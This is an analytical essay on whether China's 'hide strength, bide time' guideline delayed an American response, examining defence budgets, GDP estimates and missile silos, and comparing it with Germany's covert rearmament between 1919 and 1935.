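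In October 2013 Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, called for a diplomacy of "striving for achievement" (*fenfa youwei*) towards China's neighbours. The phrase kept the idea of accomplishing something but dropped the idea of hiding strength. Doshi notes that Xi has spoken repeatedly since 2017 of "great changes unseen in a century", and takes this as the start of a third, global strategy.

### A strategy for a weak China

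Doshi argues that China's strategy depends on how powerful and threatening its leaders think the United States is. After the Tiananmen Square protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, they set out to quietly weaken American influence in Asia. They acquired weapons suited to thwarting American forces, used trade agreements to limit American economic pressure, and joined regional institutions to stall them. After the 2008 financial crisis, they concluded that the United States was weakening and began to build their own regional order more openly.

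Doshi draws on a database of party documents, memoirs and officials' daily records. The party ranks its statements, from the "line" down to "guidelines" and then "policies", and Doshi tracks how these formulas change over time. Because words alone could mislead, he also requires evidence that China's institutions could carry out the strategy and that China's behaviour was consistent with it.

Deng's recorded words give this reading some support. In April 1992 he spoke of working quietly for some years, after which China would carry more weight, and one of his reasons for refusing to lead the developing world was that China was too weak. Zhang's account of the Chinese debate also gives it some support. The mainstream view in 2008 was that China should keep to the guideline because the balance between its own condition and its international capabilities had not fundamentally changed. This argument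 defends restraint, but it implies that the case for restraint would weaken once China was strong enough.

Yamazaki gives evidence against treating the phrase as China's master plan. It is missing from party congress documents and the Foreign Ministry's own yearbooks. Jiang did not use it in his eulogy for Deng in 1997, and neither did Hu in his speech on the centenary of Deng's birth in 2004. Yamazaki thinks the ministry started promoting the phrase in 1996 to restrain hardliners at home. China had just been through a crisis over Taiwan, and nationalism was rising. The ministry needed room to make concessions in negotiations such as those over joining the World Trade Organization, and following Deng's guidance made it hard to accuse its diplomats of weakness.

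Yamazaki admits that his case is circumstantial, and it explains the phrase's later popularity better than its first appearance. The Propaganda Department reportedly included the phrase in instructions to the media in early 1992, well before the Taiwan crisis. Hu also used it at a 2006 foreign-affairs conference that every member of the Politburo's Standing Committee attended, so it may have expressed what the leadership wanted even if it lacked official status.

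### A habit of modesty

Yang says the phrase has "nothing to do with revenge or aggression". He recalls a senior American diplomat asking him when China planned to show the United States the sword it was hiding under the table. In his view, the guideline was never temporary and means working calmly and diligently without ostentation, "when one has the wind in one's sails" as much as in hard times. He was writing for foreigners in a state-run English-language newspaper, so he would probably have said this whether or not it was true.

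Zhang, who has no obvious need to reassure anyone, makes a more detailed case. He argues that a strategy identifies a goal, partners and an opponent, as China's alignment with the Soviet Union did in the 1950s, whereas *taoguang yanghui* is a posture of not confronting others, not making enemies, not carrying the socialist banner and not taking the lead. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, China condemned the invasion at the United Nations but did not organise mass rallies, as it had over Panama in the 1960s. It also abstained on the resolution authorising force against Iraq. Zhang also thinks the posture suited Deng personally, since he ran the country without taking its highest posts and made only eight foreign trips after 1978.

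But the same conduct may also have been calculated. Zhang's translators mention that James Lilley, then the American ambassador, hints in his memoirs at a bargain over Iraq, in which Qian would meet Bush if China did not block the resolution. Qian met Bush on 30 November 1990, the day after the vote. Deng also said he objected to bragging because it would bring trouble.

### What would tell them apart

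Both readings predict much the same behaviour for the period when China was weak, so the evidence from the early 1990s does little to show which is right. Their predictions differ once China is strong. If the restraint was temporary, it should fade as Chinese leaders come to think that the United States can no longer easily stop them, but if it was a settled habit, it should last.

China's restraint did fade after 2008, which favours Doshi's explanation, but other things changed too. Chen describes nationalist public opinion pushing the government to be tougher, and China later got a new leader. Deng could have been sincerely modest and his successors could have dropped the habit. A better test would be a period when Chinese leaders raised their estimate of American power. Chen describes something like this, writing that China was optimistic in 2007 that power would shift its way but had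 more sober forecasts by 2010. In January 2011 it resumed military contacts with the United States that it had suspended a year earlier. This fits Doshi's explanation, although Chen also thinks China had learned how damaging friction with its neighbours could be.

Internal documents could better establish what the phrase meant. An instruction to hold back until China reached a certain level of strength would strongly support Doshi's reading, and one telling officials to understate China's forces would be direct evidence of hiding strength. The full text of the instructions from 1989 to 1991 would be especially useful, because they were written before officials had to worry about how the phrase sounded in public. The official press left the phrase out of its reports on Hu's speeches in 2006 and 2009, and the party published those passages only in 2016. This may have been concealment, but Yamazaki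 suggests two other motives: the phrase alarmed foreigners, and it sounded too passive to nationalists at home. Either could have led a government with no sinister intent to stop using the phrase in public.

The most plausible reading of the evidence so far is that Deng recommended a low profile largely for prudential reasons, which would weaken as China grew. In his published remarks, he never told anyone to deceive other countries about the size or quality of China's forces, though that does not settle whether China did so.

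### Why announce it?

Zhang points out that a policy of concealment fails once someone states it. Liu Bei, for example, could not have told Cao Cao that he was growing vegetables to hide his ambitions. Zhang argues that by using the phrase in public, Chinese officials advertised their country's potential and ambitions and gave other states a reason to be wary. The game theory of secret build-ups supports him, since a rival that has been warned to expect concealment should find modest appearances less reassuring.

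Yamazaki takes the publicity as a sign that foreigners were not the main audience, since a government with something to hide would have guarded the phrase better. The government may have tried to guard it at first. Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, says that Deng meant the guidance for senior party officials, and that only a few policymakers and specialists knew of it because it was so easy to misunderstand. But the foreign press had published versions of it by 1991, and in 1996 a nationalist bestseller, *China Can Say No*, printed a list of the maxims on its back cover.

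A large state may also have trouble practising this kind of restraint in secret. Themistocles needed only a few ambassadors to keep up his story in Sparta, while China needed diplomats, editors and generals to hold back for years, and some of them wanted a tougher policy. Telling them that patience would make China stronger was probably a good way to persuade them, but it was also the message most likely to worry foreigners. China could have gone on hiding particular weapons and budgets, since the slogan revealed nothing about them, but it gave foreigners a reason to look for them, and the Pentagon had published that reason by 2002.

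## Whether China's low profile delayed a response

The United States helped China join the World Trade Organization in 2001, but no American national security strategy called China a revisionist power until 2017. By then, China's economy had grown from about an eighth of the size of the American economy to more than 60 per cent, at market exchange rates. Deng's advice to keep a low profile may have contributed to the delay. But China's growth was public, and American officials were warning about it long before their government acted, so concealment can explain only a small part of the delay.

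### What the defence budget left out

Outside analysts broadly agree that the defence budget China announces each year is incomplete. The announced figure for 2024 was about $231 billion. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) puts actual spending at $304 billion to $377 billion, or 32 to 63 per cent more. That estimate includes military research, veterans' affairs and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary internal security force.

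*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham 2024) gives a higher estimate of $471 billion. Items missing from the official budget account for $101 billion of the gap between this figure and the official one, at market exchange rates. The other $138 billion comes from adjusting for Chinese prices and wages, which nobody hid. Some of the missing items aren't secret either, since the government publishes separate budgets for the People's Armed Police and military construction. The items that outsiders have to estimate, mainly military research and some payments to veterans and families, come to at most $75 billion, about a third of the announced budget. The United States also leaves a similar share of its defence-related spending out of its defence budget, though its omissions are easier to trace.

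Some Americans believe China spends much more. In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan said China probably spent close to $700 billion. Fravel and colleagues object that such estimates count items for China that they leave out for the United States, and apply a general price adjustment to the whole budget even though advanced equipment may cost China more. If China spent $700 billion, it should have more modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than it does. Beaver (2025), in *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*, argues that close ties between the state and private firms make military investment hard to trace. This makes any total uncertain, but it isn't a good reason to prefer the highest estimate.

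Any delay depended on what Americans believed in the 2000s, and they mostly believed that China was spending far more on its military than it admitted. According to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, the Pentagon reported in 2002 that the true figure might be four times the official one. In 2005 it suggested a figure of up to $90 billion, three times the official budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Says China Seeks to Extend Military Reach*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Power of the People’s Republic of China* (2006) put spending at two to three times the official figure. Researchers outside government were less alarmed. RAND's *China's Defense Spending Is Lower Than Previous Outside Estimates* (2005) estimated that spending was only 40 to 70 per cent above the official figure.

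| Who made the estimate, and when | Estimated spending as a multiple of the announced budget |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2002 | About 4 |
| Pentagon, 2005 | Up to 3 |
| RAND, 2005 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Pentagon, 2006 | 2 to 3 |
| Fravel and colleagues, 2024 | 1.4 at market exchange rates, 2.0 after adjusting for prices |
| Pentagon, 2025 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

CSIS suggests that China's official figures may have become more accurate. But RAND's 2005 range is close to the Pentagon's 2025 range, so the Pentagon's earlier estimates were probably too high. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in 2005 that the Pentagon's estimates had long been unusually high compared with others.

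If China meant its budget to reassure the Pentagon, it failed. In its 2006 report, the Pentagon warned that unless China became more transparent, other countries would "understandably hedge against these unknowns". Debs and Monteiro describe this kind of suspicion.

China did keep some individual weapons secret. In 2005, DefenceTalk reported that the Pentagon had admitted its analysts did not know about several new weapons systems until China unveiled them. This was hiding strength in the strict sense, and it worked for a time. But the same article noted that China's official military budget had doubled since 2000, so even China's own figures showed a rapid build-up.

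### An unwelcome first place

In April 2014 the International Comparison Program, a World Bank project that measures what money buys in different countries, published new estimates of the size of national economies. Its previous round had put China's economy at 43 per cent of America's in 2005. According to Beijing Review (2014), the new round put it at 87 per cent in 2011, which implied that China would soon have the world's largest economy.

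China's National Bureau of Statistics took part in the study but "expressed reservations" about the method and did not agree to publish the headline results for China (China Daily, 2014). Caixin's *China as Responsible Stakeholder or Just 'Guest'?* (2014) cites a Financial Times report that China had tried to persuade the World Bank's analysts not to use the data. In January 2015, the bureau's head, Ma Jiantang, publicly rejected claims that China had overtaken the United States (China Daily, *China denies being world's No.1 economy*, 2015).

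Few governments object to such a flattering statistic, but China had an interest in seeming poorer, since developing countries get easier terms in trade and climate agreements. There were also sound reasons to doubt the statistic. Beijing Review pointed out that China could not buy foreign missiles or ships at Chinese prices, and Fravel and colleagues make much the same argument about military spending.

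Part of the jump from 43 to 87 per cent also came from a measurement error. The economists Deaton and Aten found that the 2005 round had overstated consumer prices across most of Asia and Africa by 20 to 30 per cent. If the same correction applied to China's whole economy, it would already have been 52 to 56 per cent the size of America's in 2005. Americans who relied on the old figure underestimated China, but the error affected two continents, so it was probably not a Chinese deception.

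The World Bank published the results anyway, and newspapers around the world reported that China was about to overtake the United States, so China's attempt to keep a low profile failed in this case.

### Silos in the desert

The missile silos that researchers found in 2021 are a better example of hidden strength. China had operated about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles for decades. Kristensen and Korda (2021) describe how outside researchers found three new fields, with nearly 300 silos in all, within about two months. China began building the first field, near Yumen in Gansu province, in March 2020. The Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, disclosed it at the end of June 2021.

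Korda found the second field himself, near Hami in Xinjiang, on commercial satellite images. It was only about five months old when the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* appeared in July. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, a US Air Force research institute revealed the third field on 12 August, three or four months after work on it started.

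So China kept the first field from the public for about fifteen months and the others for less than half a year. The American government may have known earlier. Its officials had been saying for several years, without giving evidence, that China would at least double its warhead stockpile.

China can hardly have expected to keep the fields secret for long. Builders set out the Yumen and Hami silos in a regular grid, about three kilometres apart, in open desert, though they put domes over the silos and usually removed them only after finishing the more sensitive work underneath. The contents of the silos are much harder to see than the silos themselves. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread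 loading. They estimate that China has about 620 warheads, up from the Federation's estimate of 350 in 2021. They can reach the Pentagon's total of over 600 only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos.

Chinese officials have neither denied the three fields nor said much about them. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports that a government white paper in November 2025 still described the country's nuclear forces as being at the "minimum level required for national security". The claim is difficult to disprove because China has never defined the minimum.

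Before 2020, American intelligence agencies tended to overestimate how many warheads China would have. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 within ten years, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. More recent projections have been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the general in charge of American nuclear forces as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate", though this can be true only of recent estimates.

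Hiding the silos could not have delayed American hostility, because China began building the first field more than two years after the United States had changed its strategy. The silos may have been a response to that hostility.

### How the United States responded

After the Tiananmen Square killings, Congress reviewed China's ordinary trading terms every year and could threaten to withdraw them. China wanted that threat removed. In May 2000 the House voted 237 to 197 to make the terms permanent, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Doshi counts this as a success for the quiet strategy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*.

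In November 2011 President Obama announced that the United States would prioritize Asia and station marines in northern Australia. This policy, known as the "pivot", consisted mainly of military deployments, diplomacy and a regional trade agreement. The United States continued to trade with China much as before. The larger change came with the national security strategy of December 2017 and the tariffs of 2018. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

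In 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other to more than 100 per cent. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to undo many of the year's measures, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported a further agreement in September 2026 that extended the truce by two months. According to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026), China's part of the truce now runs to 10 January 2027, with an additional 10 per cent tariff on American goods still in place.

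By 2025 China was much better able to resist. The Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* attributes the truce to "mutually assured supply chain disruption", meaning that each country can cut off supplies the other needs. The Pentagon also softened its language, three months after China paraded new nuclear missiles through Beijing. Its December 2025 report called it "logical" for China's military power to grow with its economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*. The truce and the softer language would fit Fiammenghi's idea that resistance weakens once a state becomes strong enough, although they may only reflect Trump's preferences.

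The years before 2017 were therefore valuable to China, whatever caused the delay.

### The warnings came first

The American response came more than a decade after Americans discovered how strong China was becoming. If concealment had held the response back, it should have come soon after the discovery. In 2000 Condoleezza Rice, then an adviser to George W. Bush's presidential campaign, wrote that China was not a "status quo" power and wanted to change the balance of power in Asia. The Heritage Foundation's *Pentagon Report on Chinese Military Power Deserves Careful Reading* called the Pentagon's 2005 report a wake-up call and urged the government to prepare for China's new offensive capabilities.

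Researchers also foresaw China's military growth fairly clearly. In 2005 RAND forecast that Chinese military spending could reach $185 billion by 2025 in 2001 dollars, or roughly $330 billion in 2025 prices. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates 2025 spending at $336 billion. The match is partly luck, because RAND measured purchasing power and SIPRI uses market exchange rates. RAND's forecast was too low by the method of Fravel and colleagues. Still, it was close enough to give an American government twenty years' notice that China would spend more on its military than any American ally.

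The United States had good forecasts of the shift in power but did not act forcefully to oppose China's rise. China's low profile may have played a part in two of the four common explanations for this.

The simplest alternative explanation for a slow American response is that Americans felt safe. In 2004 the United States spent nearly $430 billion on defence, in 2001 dollars, against RAND's estimate of $69 billion to $78 billion for China. Given that lead of about six to one, even an official with perfect information could have concluded that there was plenty of time to respond.

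American companies also wanted the Chinese market, and they lobbied hard for the trade vote in 2000. Their commercial interest explains the opening to China better than the sixteen years that followed, but it also helps explain when the policy reversed. By 2017 many of them were complaining about pressure to hand over their technology, and they defended China less.

The third explanation is the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001. Bush had called China a "strategic competitor" during his campaign. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and China held the plane's crew for eleven days. Relations seemed to be getting worse until the attacks, after which the United States had other enemies and wanted China's help against them. China was no weaker or more modest in October than in August, so this is unusually good evidence that American attention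 mattered independently of anything China did. Obama announced the pivot as the last American troops were leaving Iraq. But the wars don't explain why six more years passed before the United States changed its strategy.

The fourth explanation is the hope that trade would make China freer and friendlier. President Clinton made this argument for Chinese membership of the World Trade Organization. The 2017 strategy said that American policy had rested on the assumption, which had mostly proved false, that engagement would turn rivals into benign partners. So the American government itself blamed the delay on misjudging China's future intentions, not its strength. But governments often describe their predecessors unfairly. In *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that critics exaggerate how far engagement was meant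 to liberalise China.

China's modest behaviour may have helped to sustain Americans' sense of safety and their hope for a friendlier China. Governments can more easily put off an expensive response to a country whose leaders say it is poor and has no wish to lead. If it did help, the low profile worked mainly by making China's intentions look mild, not by hiding its strength.

### Was there a new assertiveness?

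The usual account is that China became more assertive around 2009, after the financial crisis, and the United States reacted with its pivot to Asia. This would be evidence that the low profile had been delaying a response, since the pivot came soon after China gave it up.

In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), Johnston disputes the claim that China's foreign policy had generally become more assertive. He examined seven episodes that commentators had cited as evidence, including the Copenhagen climate conference, American arms sales to Taiwan and Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama. In some of them Chinese policy hadn't changed, in others it had become more moderate, and in others China was reacting predictably to others' actions. He found a clear move towards assertiveness only in maritime disputes. He thinks the broader claim spread because journalists, bloggers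 and academics repeated it to each other.

If Johnston is right, the pivot is weaker evidence for the value of a low profile, because China had mostly kept one and got a response anyway. The Americans may have been reacting to the size of China's economy, which had reached about half that of their own at market exchange rates. But the American allies the pivot was meant to reassure worried most about maritime disputes, so a change in China's conduct in that one area could have mattered a great deal. Johnston's article covers only the years around 2010, so it is little guide to Xi's government, which began building military bases on reefs in the South China Sea a few years later.

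### "Made in China 2025" and the critics at home

In May 2015 the Chinese government released an industrial plan called "Made in China 2025". It covered ten sectors, including robotics, aircraft and information technology, and aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. China had supported particular industries for decades, but this plan had a memorable name and published targets, and officials and state media publicised it heavily.

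The US Trade Representative repeatedly cited the plan in the March 2018 report that justified the first tariffs, then aimed those tariffs at industries the plan covered. In June, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had begun telling state media to play down the plan. Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report to the legislature in March 2019.

Dropping the slogan did not prevent American restrictions, which suggests that publicity wasn't the whole problem. The United States restricted the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and imposed the chip controls three years later. A government can't easily make its rivals forget a goal it has already announced, and American officials could see that China had kept the policy.

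Some Chinese also thought that their country had boasted too much. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University, had claimed that China had already overtaken the United States in economic, technological and overall national strength. In August 2018 a group of Tsinghua alumni petitioned for his dismissal, saying he had misled the government and the public and made other countries wary of China. If other governments believed Hu, his claims had the effect of a bluff, because China drew the suspicion that a stronger country would face but lacked the strength to withstand it.

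The following month, Deng Pufang, Deng Xiaoping's son, told a meeting of China's national federation for disabled people that the country should keep a sober mind and know its place. Many people took the speech as a rebuke, though he didn't criticise Xi by name or blame boasting for the tariffs.

These critics may have been right, but they weren't neutral. Blaming a professor or a slogan for the trade war was a fairly safe way to criticise Xi's policies, much as diplomats in the 1990s had used Deng's authority to restrain nationalists. The stated American complaints were also mostly about China's conduct. Trump justified his first tariffs by citing intellectual property theft and other "unfair" trade practices (Malay Mail, 2025), and Americans had made similar complaints for years before the plan existed. The publicity probably gave those Americans a better target and helped win support for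 the tariffs, but it is unlikely to have been the reason for them.

China's leaders don't seem to have planned for the reaction. The political scientist Minxin Pei notes in *China's Emerging Grand Strategy* that every leader since Deng had feared that the United States would try to stop China's rise. But the party's economic blueprint of October 2015 still described a fairly benign world and put growth first. Phrases such as "complex and severe external environment" appear in Xi's published speeches only from 2018. Pei also contrasts China's apparent lack of a plan for the first trade war with its preparation for the second. Leaders who had been hiding until they were strong enough should have been better prepared when they stopped. Perhaps they thought the vulnerable period had already ended, or perhaps the low profile was never as deliberate as its admirers suppose.

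### How much of the delay was due to the low profile

On Doshi's account, China began to act more openly in 2009, eight years before the new American strategy. If Johnston is right that most of the restraint lasted until Xi took over in 2012, the United States could still see a more assertive China for five years and did not fundamentally change course. So five to eight years of the sixteen-year delay came after the low profile had ended and must have another cause.

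In the earlier years, China's low profile was most likely to have made a difference in the trade vote of 2000, which would have failed if 20 representatives had changed sides. China might have lost the vote if its government had talked openly about overtaking the United States. But Congress approved the measure even though China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and a House committee had accused China in 1999 of stealing American nuclear weapon designs. This suggests that the commercial case was strong enough to outweigh a good deal of bad behaviour.

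Hiding strength in the strict sense probably delayed the overall American response very little or not at all. Its clearest successes were a few unexpected weapons and some months of secrecy about silos. The low profile may have delayed the response by a few years by making China seem less urgent while Americans were busy elsewhere, but this is a guess, since we can't know how the United States would have responded to a more boastful China in the 2000s. The low profile could have had this effect only because the United States already had other reasons to wait.

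## How Germany hid its rearmament, 1919 to 1935

Germany after the First World War is a much clearer case of hiding strength than China, which grew mostly in public and had no treaty limiting the size of its forces. The Treaty of Versailles outlawed most of what the German army wanted, and for fifteen years German officers and officials broke the treaty and lied about it. By March 1935, when Hitler revealed a new air force and brought back conscription, they had trained pilots and tank officers in the Soviet Union, tested dozens of forbidden designs and disguised much of the cost. They could not build a large army in secret, which is probably one reason Hitler stopped hiding rearmament.

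### What the treaty banned

The treaty of June 1919 cut the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, from a wartime total of more than five million. It abolished conscription and made soldiers enlist for twelve years, so that Germany could not build up a reserve by training men for a year or two and then sending them home. It also banned military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. The Inter-Allied Control Commission, a group of military officers with headquarters in Berlin, had to check that Germany destroyed its weapons and converted its arms factories to civilian work.

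The historian Ian Johnson writes in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* that the German army feared the Allies might use its violations as an excuse to occupy the whole country. The fear was plausible. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations.

The secret nearly came out at the start. In 1919 General Hans von Seeckt, who took command of the army the following year, sent the former Turkish defence minister Enver Pasha to open talks with the Soviets. *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier article by Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes how Enver's plane crash-landed in Lithuania with sensitive German papers on board. The Lithuanians jailed him, and a junior German officer broke him out before the papers could reach the Allies.

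Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, divided the interwar years into three phases. Until 1926 Germany evaded the inspectors. From 1927 to 1935 it rearmed in secret, with no inspectors in the country. After that it exaggerated its strength.

### Evading the inspectors

Anthony Fokker, a private businessman from the Netherlands, carried out one of the first large evasions. He had built the D.VII, a fighter so good that the Allies demanded it by name in the 1918 armistice. He hid aircraft in barns across the German countryside, then loaded them onto trains under tarpaulins and rigging that disguised their shape, and created diversions as the trains crossed into the Netherlands. He saved 120 D.VIIs and 400 engines this way. He also left a few airframes for the inspectors to find, because finding nothing would have made them suspicious.

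Fokker was trying to save his company, but the German army benefited too. When its pilots began training in the Soviet Union a few years later, they flew Fokker's newer D.XIII.

Allied inspectors carried out more than 800 inspections in one six-week period in the autumn of 1924, about 20 a day. But the Allies had allowed the German defence ministry to set up a liaison office, the Army Peace Commission, which obstructed the inspectors. German officials were shocked that the Allies agreed to this, because they had expected the inspectors to turn up wherever they liked without warning. Instead, staff at many of the sites knew when the inspectors were coming. The inspectors also wasted time on rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be taken apart and reassembled as machine guns.

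The army used civil aviation as cover for training pilots. The defence ministry called its aviation staff the "Army Command Inspectorate of Weapons Schools". It found jobs for 120 former military pilots in "advertising squadrons" and at Lufthansa, the new state-owned airline. New pilots began at a commercial flying school, which did supply pilots to Lufthansa, and some then went abroad for military training.

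The Allies allowed some of the aviation work that helped Germany rearm. Germany argued that it needed aircraft for air mail, advertising and sport, and the Allies gradually relaxed the rules. In 1926 the Paris Air Agreement let Germany build high-performance aircraft to compete in air shows and set speed records. German firms later based military aircraft on these designs. Germany built the earlier aircraft openly but hid what it planned to do with them.

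### Four bases in the Soviet Union

The inspectors had no access to the Soviet Union. Its government was as hostile to the postwar settlement as the German army was, and both wanted to destroy Poland, which had taken territory from both countries. In 1921 the German army set up a secret office, Special Group Russia, to handle its dealings with the Soviets.

Seeckt's first plan was to move banned production to the Soviet Union. German firms would run factories there, keep their experts employed and perhaps supply the German army in a future war. The army put money into an aircraft works run by the Junkers company outside Moscow and a chemical weapons complex near Samara. Most of the ventures failed in the poverty that followed the Russian Civil War. Junkers lost so much money that its owner leaked details of the programme to members of the German parliament. When a British newspaper published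 the story in December 1926, the German government fell, though it had known little about what its army was doing.

The two armies paused briefly and then expanded their cooperation, now with the approval of Stalin and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann. By then they were concentrating on training and testing, which needed far less money than factories. They shared four bases:

| Base | Start | Purpose |
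|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk, about 500 km south-east of Moscow | Germany leased it in 1925 | Training aircrew and testing aircraft |
| Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow | 1926 | Testing poison gas |
| Tomka, in the Volga region | 1927, to replace Podosinki | Testing poison gas on a larger site |
| Kama, at Kazan, about 800 km east of Moscow | Work began in 1927 | Training tank crews and testing tanks |

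Germany used a cover story for each base. The army formally discharged the officers it sent to Lipetsk and took them back when they returned, so on paper no serving German soldier trained there. Lipetsk had its own customs office, so shipments could avoid the usual border posts, where someone might have noticed them. Aircraft flew there disguised as mail planes. The chemists at Podosinki travelled as employees of the Society for Agricultural Products. They tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft, and some tests were so inaccurate that the site's closeness to Moscow became a problem.

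Kama taught more than 200 German and Soviet students to drive, command and maintain tanks. Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler sent engineers there to work on prototypes. All but one of Germany's aircraft makers sent prototypes to Lipetsk, according to Johnson's *Partners in Arms* (2021), though his earlier article says that all of them did.

Unlike Themistocles, who needed no accomplice outside Athens, Germany hid its strength from two rivals by helping to arm a third, the Soviet Union, which it later had to fight. The Soviets wanted German technology in return for hosting the bases. They trained their own men there, copied German designs, and stole blueprints when they felt the Germans weren't sharing enough. According to a Soviet report, Kama led to improvements in several Soviet tanks, including welded hulls and better gun sights. German firms also helped to build and equip Soviet arms factories.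 Soviet tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, though German help explains only part of that increase.

### After the inspectors left

The Allies withdrew the control commission on 31 January 1927. After that, they relied mainly on military attachés to monitor Germany, and the German authorities could largely control the attachés' movements. Germany built new airfields and other air facilities in parts of the country that attachés seldom visited.

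Germany still took precautions. In 1932 the defence ministry classified its lists of officers for the first time. Anyone who counted the names would have found more officers than the treaty allowed, and enough trained pilots for an air force that Germany was not supposed to have. The lists became dangerous only as the army grew. Most large organisations publish similar routine records, and suddenly stopping may itself make observers suspicious.

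Germany developed submarines in much the same way as aircraft. In 1922 German shipyards set up a nominally Dutch firm in The Hague to design submarines for foreign navies, so German engineers kept their skills while other countries paid for the boats. One boat the firm designed for Finland, later named *Vesikko*, was the prototype for Germany's first new class of small submarines. The German navy commissioned the first of that class in June 1935, three months after Hitler announced conscription, so it must have prepared well in advance.

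After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the government also began to invent evidence of weakness. That year it falsely announced that foreign bombers had flown over Berlin and dropped leaflets, and hinted that they were Soviet. Hitler used the story to argue that Germany was defenceless against better-armed neighbours. In 1934 the government created a Central Bureau for German Rearmament to coordinate its many secret programmes.

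Some civilian aircraft were designed with military use in mind. The Heinkel 111 entered service with Lufthansa in the mid-1930s as a ten-seat airliner with a smoking lounge in the middle of the fuselage, where its designers had left room for a bomb bay. Even a careful inspection would have shown only that it could become a bomber, which was true of many airliners.

### Hiding the money

In the 1920s the defence ministry funded secret projects by giving parliament inflated estimates for items such as parts and labour, then spending the surplus. It put 10 million Reichsmarks into airfields and other facilities through a secret "blue" budget, and a special branch of the national audit office checked the accounts. These arrangements required the cooperation of many officials, any of whom could have revealed them.

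The Nazi government continued to hide military spending, in larger amounts. It published a "white" budget and kept a more accurate "black" one secret. In 1936 the white budget showed about 340 million Reichsmarks and the black budget more than 3 billion, about nine times as much. Both figures come from a history of the German air force and may cover only air spending. Hitler had revealed the air force in 1935, so he was still hiding its cost after admitting it existed.

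The best-known device was the Mefo bill, named after the *Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft* (Metallurgical Research Society), a company that did no research. On 23 November 1945, prosecutors at the Nuremberg trial explained how the bills worked, in a transcript published by PHDN, a French history website. An arms manufacturer drew up a bill, in effect an IOU, and Mefo accepted the debt. The manufacturer could then sell the bill to any German bank for cash, and the bank could sell it on to the Reichsbank, the central bank. Banks were willing to take the bills because the government guaranteed them. This paid for the army's weapons, but the debt appeared in neither the government's budget nor the Reichsbank's published statements.

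In *The Mefo Operation*, Haas, Reimer and colleagues describe Mefo as a letterbox company set up by five leading German firms and run by staff from the Reichsbank and the military. It had capital of 1 million Reichsmarks and eventually owed 12 billion. The prosecutors also gave a total of 12 billion by April 1938, when the government stopped issuing the bills, but the historian Roger Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, puts the total at 10 billion. Haas and colleagues date the start of the operation to July 1933, whereas German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler with Reichsbank President Hjalmar Schacht* dates the company from April.

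German History in Documents and Images estimates that the bills paid for about half of weapons purchases between 1934 and 1936. Moorhouse says they provided about half of the money for rearmament, which matches that estimate but can't be true of the whole programme, since he costs it at over 60 billion Reichsmarks. The bills therefore mattered most in the early years, when Germany also had the most to fear from discovery.

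The prosecutors told the court that the government stopped issuing Mefo bills because it no longer needed to conceal its progress in rearming. But they were trying to prove a conspiracy, and the court acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, the Reichsbank president who devised the scheme. Haas and colleagues say the bills were also meant to get round legal limits on how much credit the Reichsbank could create, so Schacht might have needed something like them even if Germany had been free to arm openly.

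Schacht also funded rearmament with money from people who would have objected. In a memorandum to Hitler of 3 May 1935, he wrote that "the credits of our political opponents" were helping to pay for armaments. The prosecutors said that he also drew on foreigners' deposits at the Reichsbank, so some foreigners were financing the build-up without knowing it.

### "The most dangerous epoch in German history"

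A government can hide weapons simply because they are illegal. Showing that Germany was also trying to get safely through a vulnerable period requires evidence that its leaders expected a preventive attack and thought time was on their side, and for Hitler that evidence is unusually direct.

The best evidence of Hitler's reasoning predates his rule. In *Hitler's Letter to Colonel Walther von Reichenau*, written on 4 December 1932, he expected the other powers to grant Germany equal rights in armaments on paper, which they did a week later. He wrote that the period after that would be "the most dangerous epoch in German history", because Germany would still have to arm. If there was ever a reason for preventive war, he argued, France would have one then, and other countries would be wary of reversing the result by force. He thought the most serious danger was "the impression of a speeding-up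 of German rearmament". This is close to an argument for hiding strength, since he was worried about what France would see.

Hitler was also campaigning for power when he told Reichenau, an officer serving in exposed East Prussia, that Germany could not rearm safely until it had a government that would unite the nation behind a single ideology. He had his own party in mind, which gave him a motive to exaggerate the danger, but he repeated the warning after he had won power.

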